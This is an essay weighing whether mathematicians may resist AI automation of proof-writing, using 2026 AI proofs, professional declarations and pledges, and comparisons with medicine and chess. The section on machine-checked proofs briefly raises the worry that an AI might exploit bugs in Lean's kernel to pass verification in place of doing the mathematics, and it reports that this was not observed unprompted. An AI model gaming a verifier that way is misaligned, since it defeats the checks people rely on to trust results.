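# Should professions be able to resist AI automation of their core work? Mathematics compared with medicine and chess

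## The question and how mathematics raised it

When a machine can do the work that defines a profession, some members will want to refuse it, slow its adoption or keep it out. Whether they may do so is a question about the ethics of work and about who bears the consequences. The question became pressing in 2026, when AI systems began to solve famous open problems in mathematics and thousands of mathematicians objected to how AI companies were going about it.

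On 6 October 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, put 722 papers on 372 open problems into a public online repository. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of the chatbot. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Someone who had spent years on one of those problems could read an answer to it that day. This raises the question of what that person may do in response, alone or with colleagues.

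### Core work, automation and augmentation

A profession is an occupation with long training, its own standards and some control over who may practise it and how. Medicine fits this description well. Mathematics has the training and standards but very little of the control, and only a small number of chess players make a living from the game.

A profession's core work is the set of tasks its members see as their defining skill, such as proving theorems, diagnosing patients or choosing chess moves. It is much narrower than the job. Mathematicians also teach and referee papers, and they have handed long calculations to computers for decades without much protest. Automation becomes contentious when it takes over the part that people trained for. Members can disagree about which part that is, and some mathematicians hold that their real work is understanding, with proof as a means to it.

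Automation means that a machine does a task itself, which can lead to displacement, the loss of paid work. Augmentation means that a person still does the task, but a machine changes how well or how fast they do it. This can lead to deskilling, where people who rely on a machine lose the ability to work without it. The line between automation and augmentation is blurry in practice. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, spent months steering its model Claude towards a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This looks like augmentation, but Claude supplied much of the argument in areas where Alpöge was not an expert. OpenAI's single prompts in October were much closer to automation.

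### What "resist" can mean

Mathematicians who dislike the automation of their work can choose not to use AI in their own research. They can also pledge together not to use it, or not to help companies build it. In the institutions they run, they can set rules, such as which papers a journal will consider or how a hiring committee should count a theorem that a model proved. They can demand conditions from AI companies, such as credit for earlier work or publication of the prompts. As a last resort, they can ask legislators to stop other people from using AI for mathematics at all.

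Refusing and pledging are both forms of *abstention*, in which members of a profession themselves decline to use AI or help build it. A legal ban is a form of *exclusion*, in which the profession stops others from using AI for its core work by law, licence or enforced rule. A journal's rule excludes machine-made papers from that journal, but readers lose little as long as the author can publish elsewhere. Demands on companies are a form of bargaining, and abstention may give those demands force, since a company that wants mathematicians' help has a reason to listen.

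Abstaining from AI needs very little justification. Mathematicians don't owe anyone a theorem, and one who would rather work unaided is using the same freedom that would let them change careers. Others may think the choice unwise or futile, but it takes nothing from them. Excluding AI from a profession's work does take something from third parties, such as an engineer who wanted a bound, another mathematician who wanted an answer, or a patient who wanted a diagnosis. It therefore needs reasons that weigh against their loss, such as protecting them from errors they cannot detect. A mathematician can reasonably abstain because proving theorems gives their life its shape, but it's hard to see why that should restrict the engineer.

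A professional's choice not to use AI is harmless to outsiders only while they can go to someone else. In medicine, if only doctors may diagnose and every doctor within reach declines to use AI, a patient cannot get an AI diagnosis, just as if the law had banned it.

### Who can actually refuse

Medicine has occupational licensing laws, which allow only people with a state-approved qualification to do certain work. In most countries a company therefore needs legal permission before its software can treat patients on its own. Chess federations set the rules of their game, so they can forbid players to consult a chess engine (a program that evaluates positions and chooses moves) during a tournament. The best engines have long been far stronger than any person, but the ban does not deprive outsiders of anything, because anyone can run an engine at home.

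Mathematicians have neither power, since anyone may prove a theorem and publish it. They control admission to their journals, jobs and prizes, and they choose which work gets their attention, but OpenAI's October papers reached the public without going through an editor. The company consulted an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton about how to release them, so mathematicians had some influence but no veto.

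### From May to November 2026

The run of results began on 20 May with a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946: how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than a grid. An internal OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements that do. *On chess and mathematics* (Haggstrom, 2026) quotes Noga Alon, a leading expert in the field, who believed that everyone working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Less than three weeks later, *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails* (Hulick, 2026) reported that the result was correct but strained the discipline's norms on checking proofs, crediting ideas and keeping research open.

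In July Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, the claim that if a polynomial map's derivatives meet a simple condition, another polynomial map can undo it. The counterexample fitted in a tweet. Days later, on 24 July, Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, told the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia that AI had brought on "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices" (Howlett 2026, *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*).

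On 1 August OpenAI published ten results in a 253-page manuscript, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026). According to OpenAI, each result resolves a long-standing open problem or makes substantial progress on one, in fields including high-dimensional geometry, coding theory and group theory.

The Navier-Stokes result followed on 8 September. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down had been an open question for about 90 years, and it is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar award. OpenAI's system proved that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down, in finite time. The work took 88 hours and 10,000 AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026).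 In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson puts the computing bill at about $15 million or more. He also notes that the proof covers flows with a smooth external force, leaving the unforced case open, and that probably no human had yet read and understood its 166 pages.

The dispute also turned bitter at this point. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on the problem with Alpöge, gave an account that differs substantially from OpenAI's. Both sides agree that the work rests on an approach pioneered by two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Two days after the announcement, Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI start-up, warned some 150 people at Berkeley that students might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed. The audience reacted angrily, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI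 the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026).

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviews the figures for OpenAI's October release. OpenAI had set the model about 4,000 major problems, counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, and reported special cases of another 27%. It had already withdrawn three proofs. The most striking paper in the release was a partial step towards the Riemann hypothesis, and it remained the best result on the subject for about six weeks.

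The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies that the number of primes up to *n* never differs from its predicted value by much more than the square root of *n*. The generalized version covers a family of related functions that describe how primes are distributed in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of both, found with Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) explains that the proof was released as about 17 million lines of computer code, without a paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

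Three days later Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. The theorem is that no method using a reasonable number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a matrix, although a fast method exists for the closely related determinant. Aaronson covered the result in another post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

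### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Alpöge and Claude produced the Riemann proof in Lean, software that checks a mathematical proof step by step once a person or an AI has written it in a formal language. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such proofs used to be very slow to make. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on stacking spheres took about 20 years of human labour. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had turned the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

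The phrase "checked in Lean" can mislead. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, recommends first asking whether the formal statement matches the one in ordinary mathematics, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement and no other, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. Buzzard illustrates the first question with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but nobody could prove it. Similarly, of the 290 October theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

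The Riemann proof passed all four tests within a day or so. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), written by the people who maintain Lean's main library, reports that the statement was already in that library, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly this statement. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof. This last test became more important during 2026, when AI models got good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel, the small component that has to approve every proof. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) never having seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to.

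So the theorem is true, but a Lean check does not show that the accompanying written argument is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a deliberately wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the chatbot to put this argument into Lean, it found the right factors and returned a valid proof, so the check succeeded even though the written argument was wrong. They also found mismatches in OpenAI's Navier-Stokes release. One estimate in OpenAI's paper needs four extra derivatives, while the matching Lean code needs five. They do not claim that OpenAI's paper is mistaken, only that the Lean code cannot be used to confirm that it is correct.

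A Lean check does not show that anyone understands the proof. Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced on 20 November by how far people had "digested" them, and placed the Riemann proof last because it existed only in Lean. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo immediately began writing a readable account with help from several AI systems. By 22 November the draft, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), had reached 265 pages. Rubinstein describes it as reducing the hypothesis to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. Aaronson expects that people will need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves. AI has therefore finished the core work of mathematics on this problem if that work is establishing what is true, but not if it is understanding why, which people have barely started to do.

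### Two comparisons

Suppose AI treated patients better than doctors do, and doctors asked to keep it out of medicine because the work was their calling. Critics of the mathematicians expect most people would refuse the request, since patients' health matters more than doctors' attachment to their work. They ask why mathematicians should get a different answer.

The other comparison is with chess. In 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. People kept playing chess and watching each other play, which some take as a sign that human mathematics could continue too. Whether it could depends partly on how much of the value of mathematics is instrumental value and how much is value in human performance. Instrumental value is a result's usefulness for some further purpose, whoever or whatever produced it, while value in human performance depends on a person having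 done the work.

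## The case for resisting: what mathematicians said in 2026

In the documents they published between June and September 2026, mathematicians asked AI companies to behave differently and colleagues to think harder about when to use AI. Several hundred of them also made personal pledges. They did not propose a law against machine-made proofs in any of these documents. The comparisons with medicine and chess both treat mathematicians as a profession trying to keep a machine out, which is more than they asked for.

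### What they asked for

The earliest statement, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), grew out of a September 2025 conference in the Netherlands attended by about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists. A working group of 16, convened by Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology, spent the next eight months on the text. According to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*, the group published it on 2 June 2026, after every member had accepted the full text. The International Mathematical Union, the discipline's world body, endorsed it, and the declaration's website lists 2,616 signatories.

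The working group starts from what it thinks mathematicians value. Proofs should give certainty and also explain why a result is true. Results should have named authors who answer for them, and anyone should be able to check an argument without proprietary equipment. Mathematicians should judge work by shared standards and decide for themselves which questions matter. The group argues that AI threatens all of this, and most of the document is advice on how to respond. It advises individual mathematicians to disclose their tools, take responsibility for correctness and consider whether to use AI at all, even if avoiding it delays their results. It wants professional bodies to insist on peer review and refuse to let companies train models on papers without consent. It also wants companies to meet the standards that academics expect of each other.

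The group also wants governments to regulate the AI industry, but its reasons are warfare, surveillance, misinformation and environmental damage rather than AI's use in proving theorems. In the press release, posted on the blog Silicon Reckoner, the group makes clear that it is not seeking a ban on AI.

The second document took about a week to prepare. On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a joint declaration. They range from Pierre Deligne, who won in 1978, to Yu Deng, who won in 2026. Tao (2026) reproduces the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* and regrets that there was no time to consult more widely, as the Leiden group had done. The medallists argue that AI companies solve problems to show how strong their models are, whereas mathematicians solve them to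 gain insight, and that the companies' race harms the subject. By 16 September more than 7,200 people had signed. Some medallists did not, including Timothy Gowers, who published his reasons.

The medallists made almost no concrete requests. They wrote that mathematicians, companies and society must deal with these issues urgently, without saying how, and accepted that AI could enhance and speed up genuine mathematical study. More specific demands came from AGMAI, the advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study. Martin Hairer, a member who also signed the declaration, traces the group's origin to OpenAI's response to the medallists. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) insists that the group's nine members are unpaid and independent of OpenAI.

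AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published on 29 September, drew on more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians. It asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outside researchers cannot use, and set out how they should release results if they continued. The first request would come close to exclusion if it were enforceable, but AGMAI can only ask companies to comply.

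The Association for Human Mathematics (2026), or AHM, announced itself on 12 September as a collective of mathematicians at all career stages. Preparations began before the Navier-Stokes news. Membership is free and public, and open to anyone in mathematical research from graduate students upwards. According to its *Members* page, everyone who joins commits not to give commercial AI companies technical labour, mathematical knowledge, consultation or publicity. Members also commit not to publish mathematical text that an AI model generated, including referee reports, lecture notes and teaching materials.

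Members who make an optional third commitment join an "AI-free caucus" and look for proofs, explore examples and pose research questions without prompting AI tools. Other members can still ask a model for a proof, as long as they write the paper themselves.

In early October the AHM's page listed 808 members, 532 of them in the AI-free caucus. By 21 October there were 1,008 and 654, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l'IA d'OpenAI* (2026). The association gained these 200 members in about two weeks, during which it called on mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The share who abstain from AI in research stayed at about 65%. Even so, only about one person had joined the AHM for every seven who signed the medallists' declaration in its first five days. This is unsurprising, since signing requires no sacrifice, while the AHM's commitments can require a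 member to give up a well-paid job.

The pledges are promises to abstain and bind only the people who make them. The Leiden group and AGMAI mostly want conditions placed on companies. Rules that bind other people come up only for institutions that mathematicians already run. The AHM has working groups on teaching, hiring and journal policies, which had not yet released their proposals in late October.

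### Understanding as the product

The objectors' main argument starts from the view that mathematicians' job is to help people understand mathematics, and that proving theorems is one way to do it. William Thurston, a Fields medallist who died in 2012, argued this in the 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*. One of Thurston's examples was the four-colour theorem, that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by having a computer work through a very large number of cases, and many colleagues disliked the proof. Thurston thought that few of them doubted the theorem, but that they wanted to know why it was true, which a long list of cases didn't explain.

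*Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao 2026) cites Thurston's essay, and the 2026 objectors repeat the essay's main point. Peter Scholze, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics, endorsed the Leiden text because he believes the goal of research is human understanding, which needs a community of human mathematicians. He works on ideas without AI and mostly avoids reading AI-generated text.

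Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, gives the fullest version of this case in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026). He describes a solution as one step in a longer process. Other people then have to absorb it, simplify it and connect it to what they know, which can take more effort than the discovery did. Human authors usually start with a messy proof too, but they try to clean it up, while current models often leave theirs cryptic and full of needless calculation. Working through such a proof is unpleasant, and the community gives little credit for it.

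The medallists go further and warn that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could destroy the conditions that produce new ideas. They don't explain how, but Cohn's remark about credit suggests one way. If the first solution to a problem earns most of the credit and a company has already published one, mathematicians have much less reason to look for a proof that explains the result.

Cohn argues that answers alone serve people badly, even an engineer who wants nothing more, because people who don't understand a subject rarely ask the question that would help them most. Cohn's example is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, which relates the prime factors of *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. Other mathematicians have not been able to follow the proof, and even if it is valid, it has had little influence.

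The example of Mochizuki's proof is weaker than it looks, because people who cannot follow the proof also cannot tell whether it is right. A proof that Lean has checked leaves no such doubt. Number theorists had proved many theorems of the form "if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds, then…", and the proof by Alpöge and Claude made them unconditional before anyone had understood it. So an answer without an explanation can be valuable even to mathematicians.

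Timothy Nguyen, an AI researcher at Google DeepMind, adds that mathematicians have long built on results that no individual fully grasps. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Nguyen mentions the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans thousands of pages and several decades. That is a fair point about individuals, but each part of the classification had an author who understood it and could answer questions about it, which is not true of most of the Riemann proof.

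The argument from understanding is a good reason to abstain, because someone who works on a problem in order to understand it gains little by asking a machine for the answer. It also supports a condition on companies that AGMAI has drafted. Under that condition, a company that releases results no person understands should pay, through existing nonprofits, for the work of understanding them, and should let mathematicians direct that work.

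This argument does not support exclusion. An unread proof does not reduce anyone's understanding, and anyone who wants a better proof can still look for one. In its founding statement, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) makes the stronger claim that automation undermines the field because mathematical expertise grows through writing and careful thought. This is a prediction of deskilling, and the AHM gives no data to support it.

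### Open problems as a shared stock

Cohn says the lists of open problems that mathematicians publish are usually invitations, though outsiders tend to read them as requests for help. Someone who takes up a problem benefits from the judgement of whoever posed it, and in return explains the solution to others and poses new problems. The medallists add that they often choose a student's problem mainly for the skills the student will gain.

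OpenAI's October release interfered with this arrangement. Tao said it had disrupted some junior researchers' projects and could discourage people from sharing the problems they hope to work on (EconoTimes, *Terence Tao Says OpenAI Math Release Disrupted Junior Researchers' Work*, 2026). If mathematicians started keeping their problems secret, everyone would be worse off, including the companies, which test their models on problems mathematicians pose.

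It's hard to tell how much of the stock of unsolved problems has gone. Roughly nine in ten of the problems that OpenAI set its model still had no published answer at the end of October. But a doctoral student needs a problem that is unsolved, worth solving and not too hard, and those are probably the ones a model solves first. A student could still learn a lot from a problem that AI has solved, as students do from textbook exercises with answers in the back, but would struggle to get a thesis or a job out of it because universities reward new results.

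Cohn thinks it is unreasonable to hope that a problem stays open until you can solve it yourself. Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal for solving a problem that Cohn had worked on for years, how to pack spheres as densely as possible in eight dimensions, and Cohn counts this as a gain for everyone. If Cohn is right, the objection to OpenAI has to be that the company uses problems shared by the whole field and gives too little back, not that its model solved them. That objection justifies demanding clear explanations, and perhaps some warning before a release so that students can change direction, but it doesn't give anyone the right to reserve a problem, since nobody owns one.

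### Credit, consent and checking

A mathematician can spend years on one theorem and get a single line on a CV for it. In *The Leiden Declaration*, a commentary on the document of that name, Bachman explains that the real rewards come later, as invitations, grants and promotion, and all depend on other people giving credit. The Leiden group objects that models trained on published papers often fail to cite the work they draw on. It also accuses developers of getting much of their training data by exploiting licences not written with AI in mind, or by breaking copyright.

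It was easy to see what the Navier-Stokes proof owed to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, but tracing such influence across hundreds of papers is much harder. Bachman thinks good citation would solve only part of the problem, because mathematicians cite the work they use directly and not the work behind it. Later authors who cite an AI's proof are therefore likely to leave out the human papers it built on.

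These complaints support setting conditions for AI companies. A company could license its training text, and it could search the literature before release, which AGMAI wants even where the model found an idea independently. The complaints also give mathematicians a reason not to help a company that refuses these conditions. They don't support excluding AI from mathematics, because a company could meet every condition and still prove any theorem it chose. They also aren't specific to mathematics, since illustrators and novelists can make the same complaints, and the Leiden group says it is writing in solidarity with them.

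The argument about checking has changed since June. The Leiden group, writing about AI as it stood in May, worried that models could produce plausible but wrong proofs faster than referees could catch them. Referees are still under pressure, and the AHM describes an explosion of AI-coauthored journal submissions, but Lean can now do much of this checking. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes trust in mathematics as moving from the referee to the Lean compiler. Lean helps only when a paper comes with Lean code for the theorem it announces, and some papers in OpenAI's October release did not.

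Reading new mathematics is now a bigger bottleneck than checking it. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, a model that began training on 28 August had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems by 21 September, a pace that surprised the company's mathematicians. In November, *Calabi-Yau at 50* reported that mathematicians around the world were still trying to understand the October papers.

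The objectors' only reason to impose rules on other people is the difficulty of checking proofs. Readers often can't tell a wrong proof from a right one, and a flood of submissions uses up the time of referees whom all mathematicians rely on. The Leiden group suggests that professional bodies could require a human description of an AI proof's central arguments, and formal verification where appropriate. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay on the Navier-Stokes affair, offers no way to slow AI down and places its hope in what mathematicians agree to accept. Such rules apply only inside the institutions that adopt them, so an engineer who wants a mathematical bound can still use AI to get one.

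### Problems chosen for publicity

The objectors also think that companies pick famous problems to advertise their models. Harris (2026), a member of the Leiden working group, reports in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* a shared worry that industry publicity distorts people's picture of what mathematics is for. The Leiden group expects two kinds of harm. The public may take success on a few mathematical tasks as a measure of a model's general reasoning, and researchers may drift towards questions that suit automation.

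The motive alone proves little. Mathematicians also choose problems partly for fame, and announcing a theorem in a press release doesn't make it less true. The complaint is stronger when it concerns misleading evidence. We can learn little about a model from a list of solved problems unless we also know how many it failed to solve, so AGMAI asks companies to publish how they chose their problems and how many others of similar difficulty the model tried without success. OpenAI partly met this condition in October, since people know roughly how many problems it set the model. All this calls for honest reporting, which wouldn't require companies to solve fewer problems.

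Companies have another reason to be interested in mathematics, which the Leiden group finds more troubling. Because software can check formal proofs, companies can generate them in vast numbers and use the results to train general-purpose models. Some of those models go into products for warfare or mass surveillance, so a mathematician who helps with the training may be helping with things they find abhorrent. The AHM similarly wants its members not to be complicit in the industry's effects on society and the environment, and this is the best justification for its first commitment. But this argument has little to do with protecting a profession's core work, since it would apply equally to a mathematician who thought AI proofs were wonderful.

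### Terence Tao's change of view

Tao's signature on the medallists' declaration drew particular attention because he had spent years encouraging colleagues to try AI. Marcus (2026), in *Two dire warnings*, recalls an autumn 2024 interview in which Tao was sceptical of OpenAI's newest model but optimistic about people and machines working together. A few months before the declaration, Tao appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI. On 8 June 2026, Quanta Magazine profiled him in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*.

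By late July Tao was warning the congress in Philadelphia of a crisis in mathematicians' values. On 9 September, the day after the Navier-Stokes announcement, he wrote a blog comment about "that infamous advertisement". *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) reports Tao's view that the situation had become much worse, and that companies were racing to build powerful autonomous AI "regardless of their actual value to society". The declaration appeared two days later.

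Tao seems to have changed position on the companies much more than on the technology. The declaration leaves room for AI as an aid to study, and Tao still uses it. In October, Tao's blog carried the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), with a note in which Tao mentioned that AI had converted the file for the blog. In September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president about the risk that AI poses to human survival. Tao supported the letter but was not eligible to sign it because of past collaborations with AI companies, according to an introductory note to Green's *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (2026).

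Tao knew the tools well and liked them, so the objections are harder to dismiss as dislike of new technology. But that doesn't show that the arguments are right, and one critic has used Tao's record against the declaration.

### Doğan's objection

That critic is M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU in Munich, whose response appeared alongside Nguyen's. Doğan first complains that the medallists stated the obvious, since companies have commercial aims and nobody had reason to expect them to share mathematicians' purposes. In his view, when leading mathematicians, Tao above all, have spent years telling colleagues to engage with AI, their surprise makes the whole community look naive.

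Doğan agrees that mathematics is for understanding. The main objection is that mathematicians' own institutions have always rewarded output. Departments count papers and citations, journals compete for results, and hiring committees judge postdocs by their publication lists. Doğan writes that it would be strange to spend decades building institutions that reward output and then blame machines for being extremely good at producing it. Twenty-five Fields medallists could have pushed to change those rewards, and Doğan thinks they wasted the chance.

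The charge of hypocrisy weakens the medallists' standing to complain, but it has no bearing on whether what they said is true. There is also a more charitable explanation of how mathematicians behaved. When only people could solve hard problems, counting solved problems was a reasonable way to find people who understood a lot, because solving them without that understanding was very difficult. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, took this view at the congress, in remarks quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*. He said mathematicians had always valued understanding and had used "various proxies" for it. AI can produce solutions that nobody understands, so counting solved problems no longer works as a proxy. A department could therefore have rewarded theorems in 2020 and distrusted AI theorems in 2026 without changing its values.

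The proxy was already imperfect. Cohn concedes that the community gives less credit for polishing or explaining a discovery than for making it, and AI proofs now need explaining. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), which followed a workshop, noted a continuing tension between the values mathematicians profess and what they do in practice. What a profession rewards is evidence of what it values, so an outsider can reasonably doubt that understanding has been the whole point of mathematics, even if it ought to be.

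Doğan's objection matters most for the remedy. If AI does its damage partly through committees that reward whoever solves a problem first, mathematicians can repair a good deal of it without any company's consent. Other objectors had already accepted this. The Leiden group lists distorted incentives among the threats it identifies, and one of the AHM's working groups deals with hiring. In October, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard and concluded that academic incentives must change. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests changes to reviewing and hiring that departments could adopt immediately, though these may mean more work for faculty. So the objection is a fair criticism of the medallists' declaration, which has no such proposals, but a much weaker criticism of the movement as a whole.

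New incentives in university hiring would not address complaints that companies trained on papers without consent or failed to cite the ideas they used. They would also come too late for a student whose thesis problem OpenAI solved in October and who is looking for a job now.

Doğan also asks why we should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems yet remain limited in some fundamental way. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the 2026 Fields medallists, predicted at the congress that within a few years AI would also propose new conjectures and insightful definitions, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). That essay replies that mathematics was never mainly about proving theorems. But the reply only helps while AI is worse at explaining than at proving, which Cohn presents as a fact about current models. If models learn to explain well, the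 complaint about unreadable proofs disappears, and a university that has just learned to reward good explanations will find that machines write those too. The objectors would then have to argue that it matters for people to work things out for themselves. Cohn believes this, arguing that nobody gains a deep understanding by passively absorbing someone else's. But that is an argument about how people learn and live, and it doesn't entitle the objectors to decide how anyone else gets their theorems.

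## The case against resisting: the comparison with doctors

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) wrote on 7 October 2026, the day after OpenAI released its 722 papers, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." It denied that the release had advanced mathematics and described putting out over 700 files at once as a show of power rather than of scholarship (AHM, *Statements*, 2026).

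Nobody asked for OpenAI's October papers, but mathematicians don't need a commission to prove theorems, and nobody owns an open problem. In January 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras, sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy several pages of formulas, nearly all without proof. Hardy hadn't asked for them, but mathematicians have been grateful for them ever since. OpenAI's papers are a fairly close parallel. Ball (2026) reports in *Will AI kill off the mathematician?* that a speaker at a Royal Society meeting later in October compared them to the undigested notebooks of a mathematical genius. Ramanujan left notebooks like that, and Bruce Berndt of the University of Illinois spent about 20 years working through them.

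The parallel fails because of what happened after Ramanujan's letter. Hardy could write back, and Ramanujan came to Cambridge and worked with him for five years. The letter also didn't solve the thesis problems of students Ramanujan had never met. So his case is a reply to the complaint that nobody asked for the work, but not to the complaint about a company publishing hundreds of papers in a day.

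The AHM also objected that OpenAI, after announcing that it had drawn on AGMAI's advice, had ignored the group's first request, which was to stop testing advanced problems on internal models. The criticism is fair because OpenAI cited the group's backing, but asking for advice doesn't commit a company to following all of it.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had more reason than most to be upset. She had worked for many years towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is infeasible to find even approximate answers slightly better than a standard method gives. OpenAI's release contained a proof. Her husband, Aaronson (2026), quotes her messages from that night in *The Mathocalypse*. She thought the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without an AI's help, and that many of its citations were irrelevant, but also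 that people could learn a lot from it. She doesn't complain in those messages that a machine found the proof first.

The AHM's line also implies that the work is for mathematicians. A surgeon could say just as truthfully that surgeons never asked for a drug that made an operation unnecessary, but nobody would consider that an objection to the drug.

### The argument in steps

The comparison with doctors is easy to put as a rhetorical question, but it is easier to assess with its steps numbered:

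1. Suppose an AI treats patients better than doctors do. Doctors may not keep it from patients in order to protect their own income or the meaning they find in their work.
2. The reason is that the interests of the people a profession serves outrank the profession's interest in keeping its work.
3. Mathematics also serves people outside the profession.
4. AI can now supply those people with mathematics that they would otherwise get later or not at all.
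5. So mathematicians may not keep AI out of mathematics in order to protect their income or the meaning they find in their work.

The claim about doctors is hard to deny. In the late 1970s cimetidine, a drug that reduces stomach acid, began to replace ulcer operations, which had been a common part of general surgery. If surgeons had tried to keep the drug off the market so they could keep operating, most people would have been outraged.

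Doctors who disagree about AI seem to accept this too. In a medical journal, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, and Vinod and Neal Khosla discussed autonomous AI and what it would leave for physicians to do. The physician Robert Wachter thinks they are too optimistic about the technology. But in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), he grants that AI will eventually be able to turn a messy real case into an accurate summary of what is wrong, which many doctors had thought only people could do. He argues that physicians also do much for patients beyond diagnosis and choosing treatments, and that patients will probably go on valuing it. His argument is based on what patients want, not on what doctors need. "Better" treatment also has to mean better in the patient's judgment, and diagnostic accuracy is only part of that.

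The principle that the public's interest comes before the profession's is too strong as it stands. If it always held, doctors could never strike or retire early, and in many countries they do both. The public sometimes even pays to keep an occupation going. Since 1981 French law has limited discounts on new books to 5%, largely to protect independent bookshops, so French readers pay more. But higher book prices don't endanger lives, and parliament, rather than the booksellers, decided that readers should pay them.

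The imagined doctors' conduct is so bad because patients would lose their health or their lives, and because the doctors would be keeping them from help that somebody else was willing to give. A more careful principle would be that a profession may not, for its own sake, block outsiders from a serious benefit that others offer them. How well this applies to mathematics depends on how much outsiders would lose if mathematicians resisted automation.

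### What outsiders would lose

Some AI-assisted mathematics has already been useful in other fields. In a blog post collected by Planet Musings (2026), the physicist Matt Strassler describes how a Harvard colleague, Matt Schwartz, used Claude to solve new classes of integrals that matter in particle physics. Schwartz then used AI to find other fields where the same integrals appear, and has worked with specialists there on dozens of projects. A ban on AI mathematics would have kept Schwartz and these specialists from getting results they wanted.

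The famous theorems are further from practical use. In October OpenAI announced a proof that the theory of the strong nuclear force makes mathematical sense. Physicists had relied on that theory for about 50 years, and Strassler thinks the proof is only mildly interesting to most of them, because experiments had already convinced them. OpenAI's October algorithm for multiplying integers broke a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. By Aaronson's account, it replaces a factor of log *n* in the running time with log *n* to the power of roughly 0.9999999999999. For any numbers that a real computer will multiply, this changes the factor by about a trillionth. The result is important because it shows that the barrier wasn't real, which interests mathematicians much more than engineers.

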